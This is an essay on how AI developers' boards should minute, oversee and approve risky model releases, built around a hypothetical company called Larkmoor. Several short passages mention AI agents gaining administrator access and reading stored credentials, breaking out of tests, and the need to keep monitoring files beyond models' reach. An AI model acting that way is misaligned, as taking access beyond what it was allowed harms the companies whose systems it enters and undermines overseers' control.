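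Many lawyers prefer short minutes because anything in them can help the other side in a lawsuit. Larkmoor's minute would let a claimant show that directors knew about an unexplained incident before customers got access. But the board paper contains the same information, and a court could probably order the company to produce it. The minute adds evidence that the directors took the incident seriously.

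That defence depends on the directors having acted sensibly. If they had read the paper and approved a full launch without discussing the incident, a detailed minute would count against them, and probably should. Hogan-Doran and Gration accept that recording a concern the board then ignores may increase directors' liability, but they do not think this justifies leaving the concern out of the minutes. Directors are better protected if they follow it up.

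Courts have differed on what to infer when minutes leave out a discussion. In a 2013 Australian case, the judge took the absence of any record as a sign that directors had barely discussed important matters, if at all. In a 2019 case, another judge said that minutes need not contain the arguments for and against a decision, and that a lack of detail did not prove a lack of discussion. Directors who keep thin minutes therefore risk a judge inferring that they gave a matter little or no discussion.

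Legal advice needs more care. Hogan-Doran and Gration describe a company that gave its opponent in a lawsuit a board paper with one sentence reporting legal advice that the risk of damages was low. The judge held that by doing so the company had lost legal privilege, the right to keep such advice confidential, over all of the advice. Larkmoor can put its legal advice in a separate annex and record in the minutes only that the board considered it. But inviting a lawyer to the meeting does not make a safety discussion privileged. Delaware courts can also order a company to show privileged documents to shareholders who have good cause, as the state's Supreme Court did to Walmart in 2014 in a dispute over alleged bribery.

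Criminals could use a description of how outside testers got past Larkmoor's safeguards, so it also belongs in a restricted annex, with only the annex number and the overall result in the minutes. An AI developer should also keep any file explaining how it monitors its models where those models cannot reach it. Not For Private Gain recounts that during the 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of the company's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials.

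Detailed records may also make directors less frank. Some evidence for this comes from the US Federal Reserve, which agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members then voiced less disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018) that members became both more conformist and more disciplined, and their measure of influence suggested that the gain in discipline was larger.

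Company directors face different pressures than central bankers do, and these studies were about word-for-word transcripts. The studies support keeping speeches out of the minutes, but provide little evidence against recording reasons and votes.

Hogan-Doran and Gration warn that AI tools used to record board meetings and write the minutes can invent or misinterpret things. This applies to an AI developer's own model, which its directors may be tempted to use. They also warn that a court would probably admit a stored transcript as evidence, even where it conflicts with the signed minutes, and they recommend a written policy on keeping or destroying drafts, notes and transcripts. A company can usually destroy these records routinely, but not when a lawsuit is likely and they may be relevant to it. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, the company secretary should assume that a lawsuit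 is likely.

### What became public in *Musk v. Altman*

*Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in 2026, produced emails, depositions and testimony about OpenAI's leadership, but it does not appear to have made public any board minutes or written consents showing how directors reviewed a model's safety. The written consent that created the SSC also remains unpublished. When Not For Private Gain assessed the committee's work in September 2026, it had to rely on trial testimony.

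The most useful evidence was Kolter's testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had requested data more often. Six months earlier, he had declined to discuss any such delays, saying the committee's proceedings were confidential (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

The testimony is good evidence that the committee sometimes slows a launch, but we can't tell from it which models were involved, what worried the committee, or whether OpenAI fixed the problem or the committee changed its mind. Minutes as full as Larkmoor's would record most of this. There is no obvious sign that disclosing the number of delays harmed OpenAI, which weakens the case for having kept that number confidential.

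### Publishing a decision log

None of the large developers discussed here (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI) is known to publish the minutes of a safety committee. They have some good reasons not to. Even careful minutes may reveal security weaknesses or customers' names, and directors would probably write less if they expected publication.

A decision log would avoid most of these problems. It is a public list of the committee's decisions, with a line or two on each and the dangerous details removed. Larkmoor's entry might read:

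> On 12 March, the board considered model L5, which was above the cyber threshold. It voted four to two, with one recusal, to refuse a full launch and approve access for 40 vetted customers on one condition. Staff met the condition on 18 March.

The company could publish each entry after 30 days, or later if it first needed to fix a security flaw. The Fed similarly publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting but transcripts only after five years. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require its business to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and that report could include a log. Not For Private Gain has asked for the report to disclose when and how the committee has delayed releases or required safeguards.

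A log that listed only formal refusals could still mislead readers. By Kolter's account, most of the delays at OpenAI came from requests for more data, so a log of formal decisions alone would have contained only two entries. Larkmoor should log every request that moves a launch date and every decision to let a launch proceed over a recorded objection. Because the company writes the log itself, an outside auditor should compare it with the minutes each year and report any missing entries.

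## Good faith and the duty of oversight

If somebody uses Larkmoor's model L5 to break into a hospital's computers, the minutes will show what Larkmoor's directors knew and did beforehand. Whether the directors are liable depends on what the law required of them. Judges in Britain and Delaware are reluctant to punish directors for a decision that turned out badly, but are harsher on those who made no effort to find out what was going on.

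### Directors' duties in Britain

The Companies Act 2006 sets out seven general duties. Three of them concern conflicts of interest, and the other four apply to any decision to release a model:

- Section 171: directors must follow the company's constitution and use their powers only for the purposes for which they received them.
- Section 172: they must act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. In doing so they must have regard to the long-term consequences, the effect on the community and the company's reputation, among other things.
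- Section 173: they must exercise independent judgement.
- Section 174: they must use reasonable care, skill and diligence.

Section 172 leaves directors a lot of freedom, because a court mainly asks what they honestly believed. They must consider the community but need not put it first. A director who honestly thought that launching L5 was best for Larkmoor would probably satisfy the section even if the risk to hospitals was considerable. If the director never considered whether the launch was best for the company, the court defers less and asks whether an honest and intelligent person could reasonably have believed that it was in the company's interests.

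Section 174 is stricter because it holds every director to the standard expected of anyone doing that job, and holds those with special knowledge to a higher one. An independent director who used to work in machine learning could therefore be at fault for missing a flaw in the tests, even if her colleagues could not have spotted it. A British company cannot excuse its directors from liability for negligence in advance, although it can buy them insurance and its shareholders can forgive a breach afterwards.

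Even so, British courts rarely second-guess how directors weigh risks. In 2023 the High Court refused to let ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, sue Shell's directors on the company's behalf over their handling of climate risk. The judge reasoned that running a large business means balancing many competing considerations, which a court is poorly equipped to do.

### Delaware's duties, and what a charter can excuse

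Directors of Delaware companies owe duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and they breach it only through gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own and to act in good faith.

The business judgment rule protects most decisions that directors make. A court presumes that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut that presumption, the court will uphold any decision that had a rational purpose.

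Directors have a second protection. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, and the state legislature responded by adding section 102(b)(7) to the corporation statute. The section lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and most large companies have used it. Since 2022 a charter can also exempt some senior officers, except in claims made by the company or on its behalf.

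The charter cannot excuse disloyalty, conduct that is not in good faith, a knowing violation of the law, or a decision from which the director took an improper personal benefit. Forgiving carelessness makes sense because directors might refuse sensible risks if one careless mistake could bankrupt them, but that reason does not cover a director who isn't trying. A Larkmoor director who misreads the head of safety's paper is therefore probably safe, and anyone seeking damages from the directors after an AI disaster will usually have to prove bad faith.

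### How the duty of oversight developed

*Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to act, since the directors had apparently never made a decision that could be challenged. Chancellor William Allen, who approved the settlement, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to them. He also warned that a claim that directors had failed in this duty was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

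In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a bank had paid $50 million after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court dismissed the claim because the board had set up a compliance programme and received reports on it. But the court adopted Allen's standard and placed it under the duty of loyalty, so a company's charter cannot excuse a breach.

Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, gives the test in two parts. Directors act in bad faith if they:

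1. completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls; or
2. set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, and so prevent themselves from learning about problems that need their attention.

Either is enough. Shareholders usually argue the second by pointing to "red flags", warnings that the board received and ignored. They must show more than a poor system or a slow response, because a director who tries but does the job badly is not acting in bad faith.

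### The ice-cream company

*Marchand* was about Blue Bell Creameries, which made almost nothing but ice cream. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* points out that Blue Bell was privately held. The duty therefore applies to unlisted AI developers too.

In early 2015 listeria in Blue Bell's products made eight people ill, and three of them died. The company recalled everything it had made, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff. It then ran short of cash and had to accept an investment that diluted its shareholders.

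Managers had received warnings for years. Inspectors had been finding problems such as dripping condensation since 2009, and tests for listeria came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. A shareholder used section 220 to obtain the board's records, which contained almost none of this. The minutes of the 29 January 2014 board meeting did not mention two positive results that a laboratory had reported in the previous ten days. The September 2014 minutes noted that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board did not discuss listeria at its meeting on 19 February 2015, although Texas officials had notified the company of positive tests six days earlier. The first recall began four days after that meeting.

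According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The board had heard some of the good news about food safety but had not been told about any of the problems.

The directors replied that Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, paid for audits and underwent government inspections, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The trial judge accepted this and dismissed the case. Strine, writing for the Supreme Court, reversed the dismissal. The manuals and inspections showed that managers were following some of the rules, but not that the board had arranged to hear about food safety. The general briefings did not show this either, since managers discuss operations at almost any board meeting.

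Like Blue Bell's sanitation manual, an AI developer's published safety framework will probably not protect directors from an oversight claim if managers run it and the directors have not arranged to hear the results. The same goes for outside evaluators who report only to managers, as Blue Bell's laboratory did.

The ruling only allowed the case to proceed. It settled in 2020 for a reported $60 million.

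### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor forced the plane's nose down. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) held that shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of oversight failure.

Boeing's board had five committees, and none of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. The audit committee was responsible for risk in general, but the complaint alleged that the committee never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from the plane's development to its grounding. A former director had said that the board had no tools for overseeing safety. For an AI developer, an audit committee that covers "AI risk" alongside tax and fraud may not be enough.

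The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains that the claim against Boeing's board had two parts. The first was that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash. The second was that it ignored the warning from the first crash during the months between the crashes.

Boeing had already given the shareholders board records. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) quotes the court's view that if those records contained nothing in the directors' favour, it was reasonable to infer that nothing favourable existed.

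The claim against Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*. Insurers paid, as they usually do, so the directors did not lose their own money.

### Officers

Managers make most release decisions at AI companies, so it matters whether they owe the same duty of oversight as directors. In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that they do, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. The defendant, David Fairhurst, had been the company's global head of human resources. An officer must gather information about the area they run and report serious warnings to their superiors. A chief executive's duty covers the whole company, while Fairhurst was mainly responsible for his own department. A shareholder suing an officer must still show bad faith.

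At Larkmoor, the head of safety would risk liability if she knew that agents had broken out of a test and she deliberately kept quiet about it, but not if she misjudged how serious the breakout was.

In March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings they received. Claims against officers can also fail because the board normally decides whether the company sues them. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to make that decision.

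### How often these claims succeed

Delaware publishes no count of how many oversight claims survive a motion to dismiss. In *Marchand*, Strine cites six earlier decisions that rejected such claims, which gives some idea of the odds. One was a General Motors case in which people had died, and another concerned Citigroup, which had lost billions of dollars.

Claims have done somewhat better since. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* mentions two more that survived motions to dismiss before *Boeing*, against the boards of a biopharmaceutical company and an auto parts company. Even so, only a handful of the many suits filed have survived, and those that do usually end in a settlement rather than a judgment on the directors' conduct.

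Most directors therefore face little risk of a successful claim, and even less if their board has a safety committee that meets. The cases probably do more good through the advice lawyers give boards than through successful claims. A board can avoid the first kind of failure with little effort by creating a committee, scheduling its meetings and requiring managers to report to it.

### Three versions of Larkmoor

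Suppose Larkmoor is a Delaware company and the attack on the hospital costs it $2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. Its directors' legal position depends on what they did before the launch.

In the first version, the board has no safety committee and no rule about reports, and its directors learned of L5's test results from the newspapers. This is close to *Marchand*. Larkmoor sells one main product, whose chief danger is well known. A claim would have a good chance of surviving, especially if a statute required Larkmoor to manage the danger. The chief executive's brief remarks on safety at each meeting would not help the directors much.

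In the second version, the committee exists and receives reports. Three reports in a row describe AI agents accessing systems that should have been closed to them, and the directors approve the minutes without taking any action. A shareholder could argue that the directors consciously ignored red flags, but would need to show that the warnings were specific and that the directors understood them. If the committee had asked for an investigation and accepted a weak one, the claim would probably fail, as a similar claim did against McDonald's directors.

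In the third version, the directors read the whole of the head of safety's paper, question her for two hours and reject her advice. They think that a rival's model is nearly as dangerous and that the monitoring will catch most attacks. They approve a full launch by five votes to two. This decision is the most deliberate of the three, and it leaves the directors best protected. They had a reporting system, they used it and they made a decision. Unless they had a conflict of interest or knew that the launch was illegal, the business judgment rule would almost certainly cover them.

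Directors who understood a danger are safer from liability than directors who never heard of it. This is partly because courts only hear cases about risks that turned out badly, and if directors had to pay for those, they might refuse almost any risk. Requiring directors to inform themselves also gives a cautious director the chance to persuade the others.

The bigger difficulty is that directors owe these duties to the company. If Larkmoor expects to earn $5 billion from L5 and to lose $2 billion if something goes wrong, the launch may be sensible for its shareholders even if the harm to everyone else would be $50 billion. The duty of oversight requires the board to consider that danger, but not to give it as much weight as hospital patients would.

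Unlike Blue Bell's board, OpenAI's has had a safety committee since 2024, and the committee has asked for launches to be delayed. In *Marchand*, the courts treated Blue Bell's holding company and its operating businesses as one enterprise. They would probably be willing to treat OpenAI's nonprofit and business the same way, though a shareholder might object that the committee belongs to the nonprofit while the claim is against the directors of the business. A claim about the Hugging Face attack would more likely rest on red flags, if any reached a director beforehand. The committee's members oversaw the review of that incident, so they could not plausibly say that a second attack of the same kind came without warning.

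### Breaking the law and taking a risk

Delaware courts treat a board that lets the company break the law much more harshly than one that lets it take a bad risk. Food and aviation regulations were central to *Marchand* and *Boeing*. In the 2009 *Citigroup* case, shareholders alleged that directors had ignored signs of trouble in the market for risky mortgages. The court dismissed the claim, holding that oversight duties do not make directors liable for misjudging a business risk.

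The closest precedent for an AI disaster is probably the SolarWinds case. Hackers hid malicious code in one of the software company's products, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. Shareholders alleged that the full board had heard nothing about cybersecurity for more than two years. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision the following year. Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business. But the hackers had broken the law, and the shareholders had not shown that SolarWinds had also broken it or that its directors had acted in bad faith. He left open whether an extreme failure to monitor a business risk could ever make directors liable. The Court of Chancery had dismissed a similar claim over a data breach at Marriott in 2021.

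The same reasoning could easily apply to L5, because criminals attacked the hospital and Larkmoor only sold them access to a model. Unless some law governed how Larkmoor tested and released the model, a court might treat even very poor oversight as mismanagement of a business risk.

No Delaware court appears to have ruled yet on whether an AI developer's directors failed to oversee the safety of its models. Most legal advice so far is for companies that use AI rather than build it. According to one such guide on Mondaq, the rules on AI are so fragmented that directors have no baseline of compliance to reassure them. Audit committees have had such a baseline for years. Without one for AI, directors can't be sure they have done enough, and shareholders struggle to point to a law that the company broke.

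California's lawsuit over OpenAI's testing is against the Foundation and the business, not their directors. If OpenAI has to pay penalties, shareholders could argue that the directors' failures caused that loss.

### When a safety framework becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

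A million-dollar fine is trivial to such a company. The indirect effect on directors could be larger, because the company now breaks the law if it ignores a promise that used to be voluntary. A shareholder can argue that the framework is a central compliance risk, as food safety was at Blue Bell, and that the board had to set up a way to monitor it. Damages would be measured by the company's whole loss rather than by the fine.

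In the third version of the Larkmoor example, the company promises in its framework not to launch any model above the cyber threshold without adequate safeguards. The head of safety tells the board that the safeguards are inadequate. The directors believe her but approve the launch because delay would cost $30 million. They have knowingly caused the company to break the law. Delaware courts treat that as bad faith even when it is profitable, and neither the business judgment rule nor the charter would protect the directors.

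Real cases will rarely be so clear. Directors will say that they thought the safeguards were adequate, and frameworks are worded loosely enough to allow that defence. SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the directors could have weakened the promise first and then launched lawfully.

The law also gives developers a reason to promise less. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 leaves out the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. It also replaces the commitment to work with outside evaluators with a statement that OpenAI "may" seek their input. If that reading is right, a board that ignored the older commitments would break a promise but not violate SB 53. The coalition also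 reports that some critics think OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, though no court is known to have ruled on this.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same model as California's law but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, where California usually allows 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 would matter to a board in the same way, to the extent that it requires a developer to follow its own framework.

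The EU AI Act goes further in one respect, because it imposes duties beyond what the developer has promised. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, test their models, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Delaware court would have no obvious reason to treat a known breach of European law as a mere business risk.

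These laws help a claim most when AI is the company's main business. In *Marchand*, the court stressed that Blue Bell made a single product. Boeing had four divisions, but commercial aircraft brought in about 62% of its revenue in 2017. Google's directors could more easily argue that model safety was one compliance risk among dozens.

### What balancing means in a public benefit corporation

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code, in *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose, but does not assign weights to them. So a board could delay L5 for a year because launching it might harm hospitals, or launch it immediately because the charter promises to spread useful technology.

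Whichever option the directors choose, they satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders under section 365(b) if the decision is informed, disinterested and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Under the same subsection, the public-benefit rules create no duty that outsiders can enforce against directors, so the hospital could not sue them for failing to balance its interests.

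The Court of Chancery first applied this protection in detail in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*. MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was about to run out of cash. Its board let two lenders convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in a funding round four years earlier. Converting the debt could have raised the lenders' stake from about 25% to 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the board should have looked harder for a better deal.

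Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price for shareholders. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors of a public benefit corporation cannot make this their only goal, because they must also consider other interests, and it dismissed the case (Glover and Korn, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*).

The court also suggested that shareholders who challenge such a decision must show that the directors unreasonably failed to become informed about all three interests. This could mean that directors lose the protection only if they are ignorant of every interest, so a board that studied revenue carefully but never asked who might get hurt would keep it. It could also mean that directors lose the protection by neglecting any one of the three, which would expose that board. The second reading makes more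 sense, since nobody can balance an interest they know nothing about, but the court did not have to choose. Glover and Korn warn against reading too much into a ruling on a thin complaint, and the decision may still be appealed.

Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) advises boards to record how they weighed all three interests. For an AI release, the minutes would need to cover who might be harmed and how badly, as well as the drawbacks of delaying it.

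A failure to balance is also hard to punish. Under section 365(c), a failure that involves no conflict of interest does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation, unless the charter provides otherwise. Directors would therefore rarely pay damages for it. Section 367 allows shareholders to sue to enforce balancing only if they own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares are listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring valued it at about $500 billion, so 2% was worth around $10 billion. Anthropic is listed, so $2 million worth of its shares is now enough.

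These rules do not replace the duty of oversight. Section 365(b) protects decisions, and a board that never heard about a danger has made no decision about it. The 2% rule applies to suits about balancing, so it should not block an ordinary oversight claim.

### What "only the mission" could mean in court

Paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires the charter of OpenAI's business to make directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues, rather than balance it against other interests. They may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain had pointed out before the restructuring that directors would have no mission-first duty unless the charter changed the default. It regards this rule as the most important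 concession that the attorneys general won.

A strict reading of the rule would forbid much of what boards normally do. If Larkmoor had OpenAI's rule, a director who voted against the four-week delay because it would cost $30 million would be breaching the charter, and minutes recording that reason would help prove it. The phrase "any other interest" would also stop directors from considering customers' convenience or staff morale, except where these affect the mission.

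A looser reading would allow most of what a stricter one excludes. Directors could argue that revenue pays for safety research, or that humanity will be worse off if a less careful company takes the lead. OpenAI's Charter, which sets out the principles it uses to carry out its mission, supports both readings because it lists technical leadership as well as long-term safety. Not For Private Gain notes that the nonprofit will receive more shares if the business's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. A director could reply that the nonprofit would spend the money on the mission.

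A court would probably accept money as a means to the mission but not as a goal in itself, so it would have to decide which a director had in mind. The best evidence would be whether the board had tested the connection between revenue and the mission at the time, for example by asking whether a month's delay would cut any safety work. A judge who accepted "We need revenue to pursue the mission" without evidence would leave the word "only" with no effect, because that argument would justify every launch.

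The rule's scope is also uncertain, because a launch is both a commercial decision and a safety decision. The rule applies most clearly to matters that reach the Safety and Security Committee, because the memorandum covers everything the committee's members do in that role. The memorandum also binds the business's directors when they deal with safety matters as a board, but it does not mention managers. A launch that never reaches the board or the committee might therefore fall outside the rule, even if the chief executive, who is also a director, approved it to meet a revenue target.

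Lawyers could also disagree about how the clause in OpenAI's charter fits with the statute. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance three interests, while the clause requires them to consider one. The memorandum describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a), which allows a charter to change how a board manages the company. A shareholder could answer that no charter can override the duty to balance. If the clause is valid, section 365(b) may no longer protect directors who follow it, because that section covers decisions that involve balancing. They could still rely on the business judgment rule, and a cautious director would have little to fear.

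A director who knowingly put profit first would face a greater risk of liability than a director of an ordinary public benefit corporation who balanced interests badly. Deliberately breaking a charter is normally bad faith, so the director could be personally liable. Section 365(c) might offer a defence, but it excuses only a failure to balance, and putting profit first would breach a different rule. OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating in the charter that a knowing breach of the clause is a breach of the duty of loyalty.

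## Conflicts of interest and recusal

The business judgment rule protects Larkmoor's directors when they vote to launch L5, but a shareholder can remove that protection by showing that most of them had a conflict of interest. A conflict is a personal interest or second loyalty that could affect a director's judgement. The usual remedy is recusal, in which the director declares the interest and withdraws from the discussion or the vote. Recusal works well for ordinary contracts, but an AI release could require most of the board to withdraw.

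### The British rules

Section 175 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to avoid situations in which their interests conflict, or might conflict, with the company's. It also covers conflicts between duties, such as those a director owes to two companies. *Directors' duties and liabilities* (2024), a guide by the law firm Thomson Snell & Passmore, gives the example of a director who sits on the board of, or owns a significant stake in, a competitor or major shareholder.

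The other directors of a private company can authorise such a conflict unless the constitution prevents it, while those of a public company can do so only if the constitution allows it. The authorisation is effective only if the meeting had a quorum without counting the conflicted directors and the decision would have passed without their votes.

Different rules apply when a director has an interest in a transaction or arrangement with the company itself. Under section 177, the director must tell the other directors the nature and extent of the interest before the company enters into the deal. The section does not require the director to abstain, but article 14 of *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008* bars the director from voting on the deal or counting towards the quorum. The chair settles disputes about whether a director may take part, unless the dispute is about the chair,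 in which case the other directors decide. Shareholders can set article 14 aside by an ordinary majority vote.

### Delaware's duty of loyalty and section 144

Delaware allows deals in which a director has a personal stake, but its courts examine them more closely. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains, the business judgment rule does not apply if most of the directors who approved a deal had an interest in it or were not independent of someone who did. The court then applies a much stricter test, called entire fairness, and examines both the price and how the board reached its decision.

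Section 144 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* offers three ways to protect a deal between the company and a director, or between the company and another business in which a director has a financial interest:

1. The board or a committee knows the material facts, and a majority of its disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence.
2. Disinterested shareholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
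3. The deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

If most of the board is conflicted, the first route requires a committee of at least two directors whom the board has found to be disinterested. The material facts include any part the conflicted director played in starting or negotiating the deal, so it is not enough for that director to leave the room for the vote.

The state legislature rewrote the section in March 2025. The old version dealt with whether a conflicted deal was void or voidable. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the new version also protects directors and officers from damages and other court orders over the conflict if they follow one of the three routes.

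A shareholder challenged the amendment as unconstitutional and lost. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that the court held in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, on 27 February 2026, that shareholders could still bring loyalty claims, but judges would review them under a different standard. The amendment also covers older deals, unless someone had sued over them by 17 February 2025.

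If the board of a listed company has found a director independent under the stock exchange's rules, a court will presume the director is disinterested unless a shareholder proves otherwise. Anthropic's directors can now use this presumption, but directors of unlisted developers cannot.

### Why these rules fit a release badly

One director left Larkmoor's March meeting because her fund part-owns one of the 40 customers that wanted access to L5. The conflict rules applied because selling access to that customer is a transaction with the company. Her fund also owns part of Larkmoor, which probably gives her a much stronger reason to favour a launch, but she did not have to leave because of that stake.

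Her fund's stake in Larkmoor does not count as a conflict of interest in law, because the fund gains along with every other shareholder. Section 175 covers interests that conflict with the company's, and the fund's interest is aligned with them. Delaware courts likewise do not treat a benefit shared by all shareholders as a director's personal interest. Under section 365(c), when directors of a public benefit corporation balance profit against the public benefit, owning shares does not by itself create a conflict unless it would create one at an ordinary company.

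This approach makes sense for protecting shareholders, but not anyone else. Suppose Larkmoor's chief executive owns 10% of the company and one independent director owns 0.1%. L5 is expected to earn Larkmoor $5 billion if it goes well, or to cost Larkmoor $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion if something goes wrong. The chief executive's share is $500 million of the gain or $200 million of the loss, and the independent director's is $5 million or $2 million. Neither bears any of the $50 billion through their shares, and neither has a conflict to declare.

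OpenAI's charter allows its directors to consider only the mission on safety issues, and a shareholding could pull a director away from it. A shareholder could argue that the shareholding is therefore a legal conflict of interest, but no court is known to have considered the argument.

### Where the conflicts come from

A developer that wants to deal with these conflicts has to write its own rules, and each remedy has a cost.

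| Source of conflict | How it could affect a vote on a release | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and pay | A launch raises the share price or triggers a bonus | Pay independent directors in cash, and ban bonuses tied to launches | Good candidates may want shares, and a director who needs the fees may avoid trouble |
| Founder status | A founder's reputation and life's work depend on the company's success | Founders present their case, then leave before the vote | The people who know the company best do not vote |
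| Appointment by an investor | The fund may want a launch before the next funding round | Keep investors' appointees off the safety committee | The investor may demand a consent right instead |
| Customer or supplier ties | The director's other company wants the model, or sells the developer chips or power | Declare the tie, and recuse if the decision would noticeably affect that company | The board loses someone who knows how customers would use the model |
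| Seats on two boards | The director owes duties to two organisations | Appoint different people, and give each board its own lawyers | Each board knows less about the other |
| Ties to government or a competitor | The director may hold another organisation's secrets, or gain from a delay | Recuse in one of the two roles, or give one up | One organisation loses an expert |

Selling their shares would be the cleanest remedy for directors' financial interests, but shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell. A listed company can more easily ask this of its independent directors. Requiring directors to hold shares for ten years would give them a reason to consider disasters that damage the company later, but not harm that falls only on outsiders.

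Investor appointees are harder to deal with because British law largely accepts their position. Section 176 bars directors from accepting benefits from third parties for being directors, but it excludes payments from a firm that supplies the director's services to the company. A fund can therefore keep paying an employee who sits on Larkmoor's board. A company's articles can also permit particular conflicts in advance, so a fund can negotiate for such a clause when it invests.

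Keeping these directors off the committee could backfire if the fund asked for a consent right in exchange, since it could use that right to serve its own interests. Larkmoor would do better to leave the fund its seat and limit what the director in that seat can decide.

A conflict can also make a director too cautious. If an investor's fund owned a large stake in a rival developer, the investor's appointee might vote to delay L5 to help the rival catch up. Larkmoor's rules should cover that case, or the founders will complain, fairly, that only people who favour a launch have to recuse themselves.

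### When four of the seven directors leave

Suppose Larkmoor decides that both founders and both investor appointees have too much at stake in L5, and all four withdraw. Delaware's default quorum is a majority of the whole board, which is four of Larkmoor's seven directors, so the three remaining independents cannot hold a valid vote.

Because the launch of L5 is a reserved matter, it does not go ahead. Under a call-in right it would, so the directors with the most to gain from the launch could secure it by declaring a conflict and leaving the meeting.

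Section 144(d), in the text published by Counsel Stack, lets interested directors count towards the quorum at a meeting that authorises the transaction. It is doubtful that the section covers a general product launch. Even if it does, conflicted directors who stay and abstain make a motion harder to pass, because a Delaware board normally acts by a majority of the directors present. If all four stay and abstain, seven directors are present and a motion needs four votes, but there are only three independent directors. If only one stays and abstains, four directors are present and a motion needs three votes, so the independents must be unanimous.

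A British company may have less trouble reaching a quorum. According to Elemental CoSec's *Model articles*, the default quorum is two, so a board of three can still decide when one director is recused, unless it has set a higher number. But the law firm Stephens Scown points out that directors of small private companies often own shares too, and that all of them may have to declare an interest in the same decision.

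Larkmoor has several ways to prevent the problem. Delaware lets a company's bylaws reduce the quorum to a third of the board, which for seven directors means three. But the absence of one independent director could then prevent a vote. The board could instead leave the whole decision to its safety committee, which has a quorum of two. The committee's current terms would need to change, because they also require the full board's approval once a model has crossed a threshold.

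The best answer is probably to let all seven directors vote, but to treat the launch as approved only if a majority of the unconflicted directors also support it. If the four founders and investor appointees vote for a full launch and the three independents vote against it, the launch fails despite the four-to-three majority. This protects the quorum and excludes nobody with useful knowledge. The four conflicted directors should still leave while the independents confer, since it is hard to discuss whether the chief executive is being reckless in front of him.

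Under the British default, the chair would decide who has a conflict of interest, and at many start-ups the chair is a founder. Larkmoor should give that decision to its independent directors instead and ask every director for a written list of interests each year.

### OpenAI's directors and their other interests

Sam Altman sat on OpenAI's first safety committee from May to September 2024, where he could help review decisions he made as chief executive. No statute required him to leave, because reviewing one's own work is not a transaction with the company.

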